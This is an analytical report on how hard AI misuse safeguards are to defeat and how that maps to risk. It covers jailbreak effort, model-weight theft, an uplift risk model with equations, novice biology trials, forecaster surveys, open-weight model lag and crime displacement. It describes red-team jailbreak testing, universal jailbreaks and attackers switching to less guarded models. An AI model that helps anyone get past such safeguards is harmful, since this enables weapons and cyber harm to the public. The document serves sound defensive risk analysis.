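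If Danzig's contrast between chemistry and biology holds, a ten-hour delay would protect less against chemical weapons than against biological ones, even if the two sets of safeguards were equally hard to beat. If a trained chemist can follow a recipe, a single successful answer could be valuable, so a safeguard that yields after ten hours loses most of its value against that person. If biology depends on practical skill, an attacker is more likely to need advice repeatedly as the work goes wrong, so the delays from repairs to the safeguard, bans and the effort per question add up.

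Attackers can also hire an expert. At $520 an hour, 40 hours of an expert's time costs $20,800, which would leave a novice with $30,000 only $9,200 for everything else. Trust matters more than money here, and lone novices usually lack it. They would have to find an expert willing to answer a stranger's alarming questions, and anyone they approached might go to the police. An organised group avoids most of that risk because its members and supporters already trust it, so it can recruit an expert from among them or train a member.

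So the critic is right about groups that do their own jailbreaking, but wrong about serious attackers in general, because some of them are incompetent. If most of the danger comes from lone novices, a safeguard that takes an expert a few dozen hours to defeat could remove a large part of the risk, as long as jailbreaks don't circulate. The same safeguard would remove very little of the risk if most of it comes from the rare organised group.

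### Restricted access and protected weights

A filter makes a well-resourced attacker work for each answer, while restricted access is meant to keep that attacker away from the dangerous ability altogether. If the public version of a model can't do something, no jailbreak will change that, so an attacker has to become an approved user, corrupt one or steal an account. That requires forged credentials or an accomplice, which take longer to arrange than another prompt and are riskier to try. A small group of users is also easier to watch.

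This is still only an obstacle for a state. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired, and a state could use any of these against an approved customer. The developer's vetting won't keep the state out if the customer's own security fails to stop them.

The weights also need protection, because a thief who copies them can remove the safeguards, as anyone can with an open-weight model, and run the model unmonitored. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power and the model's design, which is easier to steal than the weights and may be possible to infer from them. In 2024, RAND estimated that this computing cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

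S is the effort needed for the easiest way past the safeguards, so it can't be larger than the effort needed to steal the weights. At present that limit rarely matters, because a jailbreak that takes a specialist a week is surely easier than stealing the weights from a leading AI company. A state has reason to steal them if it wants to use the model heavily for a long time without being detected, but not if it only wants a few answers. Anthropic could discover the espionage campaign of 2025 because the attackers used the model on Anthropic's own systems. With a stolen copy, the same group could have continued unobserved. Better filters and monitoring make theft more attractive, so a developer that improves them also has to improve the security of its weights.

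How hard it is to steal a model depends on the thief. RAND identified 38 methods of attack and asked experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, from the least capable (OC1) to the most capable (OC5). Eight methods were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that is safe from criminals may still be vulnerable to a state. RAND thinks it could well have underestimated how feasible the attacks are, since advanced attacks often go undiscovered for years and governments keep secret most of the ones they find.

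The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent, and most staff can use the model without read access to the weights. But serving millions of customers limits how far a company can isolate the machines that hold the weights. Critics of Anthropic's earlier policy argued that no company could make its weights safe from a determined state while running a popular consumer product. Others in the discussion thought a special system without public access might be defensible, since governments already run such systems for classified work, though states have broken into classified systems too.

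Securing a model's weights doesn't protect the knowledge of how to train it. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied RAND's five levels to the techniques behind advanced models, which people can give away in a conversation or a conference talk. A state that learned them could train its own model with whatever safeguards it chose. Protection at the top two levels might require isolated buildings, government-style vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and contacts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that companies could do all this without government help, and advise those that may need it to start planning now, because the buildings and vetting could take years.

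## How can a measured cost be turned into an estimate of risk?

A safeguard that takes 50 hours to defeat stops some attackers and barely slows others, so its effect on risk depends on how many there are of each. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that developers could measure how well their safeguards held up but had no agreed way to decide which result was good enough for a given level of risk. It offers a safety case by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, as one of the possible ways to decide. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. This one centres on an *uplift model*, which converts hours spent evading safeguards into expected damage per year. The model makes the earlier comparison, between an attack's cost and its value, for a whole population of novices, and measures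 the attacker's effort in time instead of dollars.

### From red-team hours to a curve

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of an attacker's project, in the proportions a real attacker would need. The staff who build the safeguards don't see these requests, so they can't tune the system to them. If the real requests are too dangerous for testers to see, the developer can use safer substitutes, but it has to show that it trained its safeguards equally thoroughly to refuse both kinds.

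Each tester then tries to get the requests answered. A grader scores every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded model's answer. This gives a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they have got answered after a given number of hours. A tester might have five answers after 20 hours, then find a jailbreak that works on many requests and have 40 after 60 hours.

Several rules make the test easier than a real attack. Testers can start with whichever requests look easiest and submit a new answer every five minutes, with no penalty for wrong ones. Contractors earn a bonus for beating the safeguards and lose their place if they do much worse than their colleagues. They own no shares in the developer, because a shareholder might prefer the model to pass.

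The developer then adjusts each curve to include the time that would have been lost to bans, combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test. The extension is partly guesswork, since nobody has observed what the testers would do with another three months. Clymer and colleagues therefore prefer to keep testing for as long as the model is in use, perhaps through a bounty programme. The result is a probability distribution that gives, for any number of requests, the chance that an attacker needs ten hours, 50 hours or 500.

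### The equations

The model compares three situations: no AI assistant, an assistant without safeguards ("pre", for pre-mitigation), and the same assistant with safeguards ("post"). It uses these quantities, some of whose letters had other meanings in earlier formulas:

- a is the expected number of attempts per year. An attempt is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks.
- D is the expected damage from one successful attempt, in deaths or dollars.
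- T is the time an attacker is willing to spend on an attempt. It varies from person to person, and f_T(t) is its probability density, which describes how common each length of time t is.
- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it, in each of the three situations.
- Q is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time when the model has no safeguards.
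- r is the number of requests made so far.
- E(r) is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. This is what the red team measures.

R is the expected damage per year in a given situation, and U is the uplift, the part of that damage the guarded model adds:

(1) U(post) = R(post) − R(none)

(2) R(none) = aD ∫₀^∞ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

(3) R(post) = aD ∫₀^∞ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

(4) p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

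The integrals multiply the chance of success after each length of time by the share of attackers willing to spend that long, then add up the results. Multiplying this sum by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success gives the expected damage per year.

Equation 4 uses the red team's hours. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model makes 100 requests over 60 days, so that r/Q is 60 days. If evading the safeguards takes three hours per request, E(100) is 300 hours, or 37.5 eight-hour days. The novice then needs 97.5 days to get as far as they would have got in 60 without safeguards. Safeguards stretch the success curve out in time without changing its height.

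Equation 2 in the published paper mistakenly uses p_pre, the unguarded model's curve. R(none) is defined as the risk when nobody has the assistant, so the curve has to be p_none, as above. With p_pre, equation 1 would subtract the unguarded model's risk from the guarded model's. Since safeguards can only slow attackers down, the uplift could never be more than zero, and any guarded model would seem harmless.

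Equation 4 also needs a rule that p_post is never lower than p_none. If evading the safeguards takes longer than the model's help saves, the equation puts the guarded curve below the curve for no model, but a sensible attacker would stop using the model before that happened.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up to show how the risk model behaves. Suppose an attempt has no chance of success until the attacker has done enough work, and a 5% chance from then on. Enough work takes 60 days with an unguarded AI model and 240 days without any AI model. The time attackers are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, so the share who keep going for at least t days is e^(−t/60).

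With the unguarded model, e^(−60/60) = 36.8% of attackers last long enough, so the average chance of success is 5% of that, or 1.84%. Without a model, e^(−240/60) = 1.83% last long enough, and the average chance is 0.09%. The uplift per attempt is the difference, 1.75 percentage points.

If evasion takes 50 hours, it adds 6.25 days. The share of attackers who last long enough is then e^(−66.25/60) = 33.1%, and the average chance is 1.66%. Subtracting the 0.09% leaves 1.57 percentage points of uplift, or 90% of the original.

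| Evasion cost | Days needed in total | Attackers who last that long | Average chance of success | Uplift left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 36.8% | 1.84% | 100% |
| 10 hours | 61.25 | 36.0% | 1.80% | 98% |
| 50 hours | 66.25 | 33.1% | 1.66% | 90% |
| 300 hours (3 hours on each of 100 requests) | 97.5 | 19.7% | 0.98% | 51% |
| 1,440 hours (180 days) | 240 | 1.8% | 0.09% | 0% |

If there are ten attempts a year and each success causes $1 billion in damage, the unguarded model adds about $175 million in expected damage a year, and the model with the 50-hour safeguard adds about $157 million. Equation 2 as printed would give minus $18 million for the guarded model.

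The exponential distribution includes some people who give up within two weeks and so don't count as making an attempt. Leaving them out would raise every share in the third column by the same factor and leave the last column unchanged.

Adding ten hours of work barely reduces the number of attackers who last long enough, because ten hours is tiny compared with a 60-day project. This is the critic's argument about serious attackers, expressed in numbers. To halve the number of attackers who last long enough, the safeguards would need to add about 42 days, or 333 hours, of work.

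The result also depends on how patient the attackers are. Safeguards that take 300 hours to evade leave 15% of the uplift if attackers are willing to spend 20 days on average, and 71% if they are willing to spend 200.

### When most attackers can't jailbreak at all

The example so far gives every attacker the same evasion cost. Suppose instead that 90% of novices could never get past the safeguards, and that no jailbreak is on sale or in circulation. The guarded model would be useless to those novices, leaving them with the 240-day route. If the other 10% need 50 hours, as before, the remaining uplift is 10% of 90%, or about 9%. To get the same result through delay alone, the evasion cost would have to be about 120 days, or 960 hours, for every attacker.

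Safeguards look far more effective in this example than in the table. The fraction of novices who can jailbreak a model at all matters more than whether it takes them ten hours or 50. The red team can't measure that fraction, because its members were hired for their skill. If somebody publishes a working jailbreak, most of the uplift comes back.

For the same reason, a developer shouldn't average the hours before putting them into the model. If half of attackers need ten hours and half need 590, the average is 300, for which the table gives 51%. Calculating the two groups separately gives 98% and 26%, or 62% overall. Averaging the hours hides the quick attackers, who contribute most of the risk.

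### Assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They admit that some are false but argue that a developer can choose the model's inputs so that the errors overstate the risk.

The first is that a novice can't cause large-scale harm in less than the two weeks that count as an attempt.

The second assumption is that a fixed number of attempts take place each year, spread evenly over time. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a good reason to doubt this. Someone who expects a weapon to take a year and have a 1% chance of working is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. In his scenario for a more capable AI, he doubles the rate of attempts for everyone without a doctorate in laboratory biology. If a model draws in new attackers, a is higher with the model than without it, so equations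 2 and 3 need different values of a. Strong safeguards would then also discourage people from starting, a benefit the uplift model leaves out.

The third assumption, that attempts are independent, matters less than it might seem to, because expected damages add up whether or not the attempts are related. But if one attacker publishes a method that helps the next, the success curves change.

Fourth, Clymer and colleagues assume that the AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, but evidence from computer security suggests otherwise. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of attacks, with experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. In seven of the nine, current AI raised the total risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase.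 These are also estimates, which the paper describes as tentative, but they suggest that an assistant could increase the damage from a successful attack as well as reduce the time it takes. A developer could allow for this by using a higher D for attacks that involve the model.

The fifth assumption is that attackers send a guarded model the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unguarded one. This assumption can make safeguards look better than they are. Suppose that in the example, 20 of the 100 requests provide 160 of the 180 days that the model saves. An attacker who makes only those 20 requests spends 60 hours on evasion instead of 300 and finishes after 87.5 days instead of 97.5. The remaining uplift is then 61% instead of 51%. To correct for this, a developer has to know which answers save the most time.

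Finally, the model assumes that a novice makes a fixed number of requests per day and gains nothing from making more. Clymer and colleagues advise setting this number at the most daily requests an attacker could use at any stage of the project, which overstates the risk. They suggest that a developer who understands the threat better could let the number vary over the project.

Choosing high values for everything can greatly overestimate the risk. If a developer sets five of the quantities it multiplies together each three times too high, its risk estimate is 243 times too high. Clymer and colleagues worry about "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily, and they see making evaluations reliable without being very conservative as an unsolved problem. They describe several ways to make the test more realistic, such as penalising testers for wrong answers, since these would waste a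 real attacker's time, or making testers work through the requests in the order a project would require.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a different remedy. Experts give a range for each input instead of a single cautious value, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from those ranges and calculates the risk for each. A developer can see how wide the resulting range of risk is and apply caution once, to the final result.

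### The one-month rule

The estimate is only valid while the safeguards work as well as they did in the test. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer follow three policies. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below a threshold it set beforehand. It keeps testing after release, with testers who can search the internet and buy jailbreaks as a novice could. If the developer predicts from these tests that the risk will pass the threshold, it has one month to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

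Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month is arbitrary and check it with their simulation of a sudden universal jailbreak. Attackers start their projects at random times, and from the day of the jailbreak everyone works as fast as they would with an unguarded model. Attackers who are partway through keep the progress they have made. In the invented example where evading the safeguards takes 300 hours, someone who is 65 days into a 97.5-day project when the jailbreak appears has done two-thirds of the work and needs another 20 days instead of 32.5.

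Someone who starts on the day of the jailbreak still needs 60 days to finish, so in the first month the extra danger comes only from people who were already at least halfway through. In the safety case's simulation, risk rises quickly once the jailbreak appears but takes three months to pass the threshold, so responding within a month is soon enough.

The rule depends on how soon the developer learns of a jailbreak. If one circulates privately for six weeks first, the month ends on about day 72, but people who started on the first day could succeed from day 60. The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. News of one could well attract more attackers, but they too would need the full 60 days, so a quick repair would still stop most of them.

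### How much does an unguarded model help a novice?

The success curves p_none and p_pre are hard to estimate, and until recently experts had little evidence beyond tests of the model's own knowledge. The best evidence so far comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. Participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 attempting tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial compares having no model with having a roughly unguarded one, and doesn't test safeguards.

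Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had internet access but no models (6.6%). Chance could easily produce this difference. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Their clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models, though this could also be chance (P = 0.059). People with models also got further in most tasks before failing, and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

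Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI access may therefore have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, but a tenfold increase looks very unlikely.

The participants' experience supports the same conclusion. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

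The invented example assumed that an unguarded model makes an average attempt about 20 times as likely to succeed. If the ratio is instead 1.42, the trial's central estimate, and everything else stays the same, the model saves an attacker only about 21 days. Safeguards that take 168 hours to evade then remove all the uplift, and safeguards that take 50 hours leave about 67% of it. At 2.62, the top of the trial's range, the model saves 58 days, and safeguards that take 300 hours to evade leave about 25% of the uplift. These figures are only illustrations, because a ratio for single laboratory tasks may not hold for a whole attack. They show that when the model offers little help, safeguards that take far fewer hours to evade can be enough.

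The trial also found that people with AI models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average than people without them. With sessions of four hours a day, six days is at most 24 hours of work, so an attacker who had to spend 50 hours on jailbreaking to get this help would have lost time by using the model.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success in the core tasks, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had planned for. Each group had 156 hours in the laboratory, about 20 full working days, whereas the uplift model requires success rates for attackers who spend months. Participants also worked on separate tasks rather than one continuous project, and they received the materials and equipment, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

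The trial also used models from mid-2025. One of its researchers, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, noted that four new leading models came out during the trial. He thinks trials like this may underestimate what AI can do for people in practice, since many participants were slow to learn how to use it and 40% never showed the models a picture of their work. It can also take months for others to build useful tools around a new model. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their results as a worst case.

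By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models did much better on biology tasks done at a computer than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts, despite the models' safeguards. This is compatible with the laboratory trial if models help greatly with knowledge and planning but much less with work done by hand. In that case, a developer who estimated p_pre from computer tasks alone would overstate it, and one who relied on the laboratory trial could miss how much easier planning had become.

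### What forecasters expect

When trials are missing, developers have to ask experts, and two surveys give an idea of how reliable the answers are. The first, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with a strong forecasting record how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

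The experts also considered a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' parameters private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures removed about nine-tenths of the increase in risk.

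That is encouraging about the two measures combined, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from AI safeguards. The published summary also doesn't specify how many hours the protection against jailbreaks must last, so a safeguard that lasts ten hours and one that lasts a thousand might both qualify. Developers can't use the survey to decide how hard their safeguards should be to evade.

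Experts also badly underestimated how soon AI would match the virologists. Most expected it to happen after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025.

The second survey accompanied the laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the predictions of 77 people, including specialists in biosecurity and virology. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but about 7% and 5% did. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. Forecasters in this survey overestimated how much AI would help, whereas those in the first had underestimated progress.

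So experts can misjudge both what a model can do and what a person can do with it, and the errors may not cancel out. The surveys support using expert judgement only with wide ranges, and replacing it with measurements where they exist.

Learning the results changed forecasts of catastrophe only slightly. Among the 65 people who answered again, the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked about a hypothetical trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median only slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. This is partly because their question covered accidents as well as attacks, and an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. The uplift model covers attacks by novices, so a developer shouldn't multiply a forecast of total outbreak risk by a measured change in novices' success.

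### The input that matters most

The least certain input is a, the number of people who attempt an attack. Righetti estimated how often people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try to make a dangerous virus. His best guess was 0.3 attempts per million people per year, with a range from 0.03 to 3. The damage from a successful attack is about as uncertain, ranging from 100,000 to 10 million deaths if an epidemic takes off. He names these two quantities as the main sources of uncertainty in his results. The number of attempts is harder to estimate because there have been too few attacks of this kind to calculate a rate, while estimates of severity can draw on the record of natural epidemics.

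By comparison, the hours needed to evade the safeguards have little effect on the total. In the invented example, raising them from 50 to 300 reduces the guarded model's uplift by a factor of less than two. If the number of attempts and the damage per attack are each uncertain by a factor of 100, and the errors are independent, the combined estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 670. Adding a factor-of-two uncertainty about the safeguards widens that to about 700, so even a perfect red-team test would hardly narrow a developer's estimate of expected deaths per year.

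However, a and D multiply both the guarded and the unguarded model's uplift, so they cancel when a developer calculates the share of uplift its safeguards remove. That share depends on how much time attackers are willing to spend, how much time the model saves them, and how many of them can get past the safeguards at all. Estimates of how much time attackers will spend are also largely guesswork, but changing the average from 20 days to 200 raised the share of uplift left by a 300-hour safeguard from 15% to 71%, a factor of five instead of a hundred. Developers can directly study how much time the model saves with longer laboratory trials, and how many attackers get past the safeguards with tests on real novices instead of specialists.

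## What other routes does an attacker have, and should they lower the bar?

The time a model saves an attacker depends on what they would otherwise use. The invented example had only one alternative, a 240-day route without AI. Real attackers have several, and the fastest may be another AI model.

### Less guarded models from other companies

An attacker who can't get past one developer's safeguards can easily switch to another developer's model. Timm and colleagues found hundredfold differences in the cost of a jailbreak, which would make switching worthwhile.

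In the earlier example, the project cost the attacker $20,000 with an unguarded model and $60,000 by the best other route, so the evasion cost S had to exceed $40,000. Suppose a rival now offers an equally useful model with safeguards that cost $500 to defeat. The best other route then costs $20,500, and the attacker leaves the first model as soon as S passes $500. If the rival's model is less useful, so that the project costs $45,000 with it before adding the $500, the attacker switches only when S passes $25,500. Attackers look for the lowest total cost, which may not come from the model that is easiest to break.

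Which model is easiest to break also depends on the subject. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on xAI's Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Some differences between companies have lasted from one model to the next. The same attacks failed on both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model.

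### Open-weight models

With an open-weight model, an attacker needs hardly any effort to evade the safeguards and has no account to lose. The AI Security Institute tested two leading Chinese open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026, and safeguards barely hindered the testers. One of the models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a few tasks, but the testers soon got past those refusals. The Decoder reports that a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, helped with cyberattacks without objecting when the British and American governments' AI institutes tested it together.

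These models are also cheap to run. One attempt at a simulated attack on a company network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' list prices, it would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, the other model AISI tested, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On shorter tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network as a mid-range Claude model released seven months earlier, so its low price would not help an attacker who needed the later steps.

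Finding new ways to break into widely used software costs more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of summaries from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. An organised criminal group could afford many such attacks.

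Open-weight models still have one disadvantage, which is that they are less capable than the best closed models. On an Epoch AI index that combines many tests of general ability, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points, since January 2026. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the lag at three months and 7 points.

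For cybersecurity, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because the test used only a few networks. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, using Epoch's own index of cyber ability. These figures don't show a steady trend, because the general lag grew slightly while AISI's cyber lag shrank, and Epoch's later cyber figure is at the upper end of AISI's range.

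If open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, a new open-weight model matches a closed model from six months ago, but open-weight models may take longer than six months to match today's best closed model. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI says it can't predict from its results whether open-weight models will make the same jumps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 later did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

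### How the lag limits a safeguard's useful life

Suppose a developer releases a model with safeguards in January, and an open-weight model with the same abilities appears in July. Until July, the safeguards can keep those abilities from an attacker. After that, the attacker can get the same help for the cost of running the open model, and no safeguard on the January model can prevent it. By then the developer has probably released a stronger model, whose safeguards can withhold only the abilities that the open model lacks.

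A patient attacker can therefore wait for an open-weight equivalent. A safeguard that takes 1,000 hours to defeat delays an attacker working 40 hours a week by 25 weeks, or just under six months. If the open-weight equivalent is due in six months, the attacker could wait about as long and do no work. Raising the time needed to defeat the safeguard from 1,000 hours to 5,000 would add almost nothing to the delay for an organised group with years to spend. A novice willing to spend two months on a project is more likely to give up or run out of money before the open model arrives.

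AISI calls the lag "preparation time" because defenders can use it to repair their software. A six-month lag would help much less against a biological threat if the defence took years to build. The lag may also be different in biology. AISI tested only cyber ability and warns against drawing conclusions about anything else.

The protection also weakens in stages. Most people can't run the largest open-weight models at home, so an attacker at first has to use rented machines or another company's service, and either could leave records. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year. After that, someone at home can get comparable help without a provider that could monitor them. Because anyone can copy an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it if it proves harmful.

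### Routes without an AI model

Search engines and scientific literature are nearly free, but an attacker needs time to find the right information and knowledge to recognise it. Judging by the trial that Hong and colleagues ran in mid-2025, a search engine was then a good substitute for an AI model in laboratory work. It was a much poorer substitute in the computer-based biology tasks that Zhang and colleagues studied. An attacker's project may include both kinds of work, so the time and knowledge needed to do it without AI depend on which steps the attacker finds hard.

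Hiring an expert costs far more. If an expert charged $200 an hour, to invent a rate, 300 hours of advice would cost $60,000, twice the novice's budget. The attacker also risks exposure, as with hiring a jailbreaker. If each expert has a 10% chance of going to the police when approached, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five will. An expert may also know less than a model. UK AISI reported in late 2025 that models had matched its baseline of PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and now exceeded it by up to 60%. But a human expert can also do the practical work, which a novice may need more than another answer.

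Attackers have also managed without AI. Aum Shinrikyo made sarin in the 1990s with its own chemists and a great deal of money. Someone without such resources may settle for an attack that needs little skill, such as one with a vehicle or a gun. The cost A in the earlier inequality doesn't cover this switch, because it was for causing the same harm by another route. The simpler attack would still be terrible, but it would usually kill far fewer people than the weapon the attacker first had in mind, so a safeguard that causes the switch has prevented most of the harm.

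### Do blocked attackers move?

The argument so far assumes that attackers will take any other worthwhile route. In practice, they may not know about it, may dislike it, or may lose interest. Criminologists call switching to another target, place or method *displacement*, and have looked for it for decades.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, such as better locks or street lighting. Crime had moved in 26% of the 574 instances where the reviewers could check for it. In 27%, the opposite happened, and crime also fell outside the area or target that the measure was meant to protect. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, when crime did move to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

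The true amount of displacement is probably higher than the review suggests, because researchers find it only where they look for it and can easily miss a burglar who takes up fraud in another city. Even so, the evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that stopping people in one place just sends them all somewhere else.

A change to Britain's gas supply gives evidence about people with a much stronger motive. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) examines suicides in England and Wales while suppliers were removing poisonous carbon monoxide from household gas. Suicides by gas fell from 2,368 in 1963 to 23 in 1975, and total suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693. Suicides by other means therefore rose by 324, about 14% of the fall in gas suicides. Even if all 324 people would otherwise have used gas, most people who would have used gas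 did not switch to another method. Suicides were rising in most other European countries at the time, so a general improvement in people's lives is unlikely to explain the fall.

Terrorists behaved differently, shifting to other kinds of attack when one became harder. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 to test whether the number of each type changed when a new policy began, after accounting for earlier attacks of every type. After American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking and assassinations increased. When the United States fortified its embassies, armed occupations fell in the long run and assassinations rose.

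The timing doesn't prove that each policy caused the whole change. For example, the United States and Cuba also agreed to act against hijackers in early 1973. But the pattern fits organisations that want publicity or concessions and can get them in several ways.

The study of terrorists is the closest comparison to planned mass harm. Most burglars take opportunities as they arise, and many suicidal crises pass quickly, whereas someone who plans an attack for months has time to look for another method. The gas study is a better guide to people who ask a chatbot for something dangerous on impulse. Like household gas, a chatbot is always at hand, and some of these people probably won't look for a substitute if it refuses. But the evidence on committed terrorists concerns methods they already had the skills to use, so it doesn't show that a group would find another way to make a weapon it couldn't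 make without help.

The quality of the substitute matters as much as the number of people who switch. Suppose a safeguard blocks 100 attackers who would each have had a 5% chance of success with the model, for an average of five successes. If half of them move to a route with a 1% chance, they achieve 0.5 successes on average, and the safeguard has prevented 90% of the harm. If 90 of them move to an equally useful model from another company, they achieve 4.5, and the safeguard has prevented only 10%. The second case is more worrying because switching to another chatbot is much easier than finding an expert or learning to do without AI.

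There is little direct evidence of how often attackers switch between models. A developer that bans an account can't see what its owner does next. Developers could learn something by comparing with each other the accounts they ban for attempted weapons work, if privacy law allows it. Until someone does this, a developer shouldn't assume either that everyone it blocks gives up or that everyone switches to another model.

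### The case for counting only what a model adds

A model's *marginal risk* is the risk it adds to what attackers could already do. The best-known argument for judging models by their marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Critics wanted to restrict open-weight models because people might use them to do harm. Kapoor and colleagues objected that a model can produce dangerous information without adding to the danger if a search engine already supplies the same information.

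Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models, which is the risk they add to what already existed. An analyst first names the threat precisely, then works out how large the risk was before open models and how well existing defences dealt with it. The analyst next examines the evidence that the models increase the risk, assesses how easily society could defend against the increase, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to research on misuses ranging from phishing to bioweapons, and concluded that the studies weren't sufficient to establish the marginal risk.

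The argument for lowering the bar is persuasive when an attacker's other route is equivalent. A filter that blocks textbook chemistry frustrates students without stopping anyone who has the textbook. Comparing routes can also show where protection would do more good. If attackers can easily get instructions elsewhere but can't easily get a particular material, controlling that material will prevent more harm than adding another filter.

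Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that tools that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. They disagree partly about how easily society can adapt, which is why Kapoor and colleagues made defence a separate step.

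### Against which year, and against whose tools?

To measure marginal risk, a developer has to decide what the attacker would have without the model. In a footnote to its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic defines harm as what high-capability AI systems add to a world where attackers have only the kinds of tools available in 2023. The footnote refers to AI systems in general, so a model released by a rival in 2025 counts as part of the added danger, and Anthropic can't use it to justify weaker safeguards.

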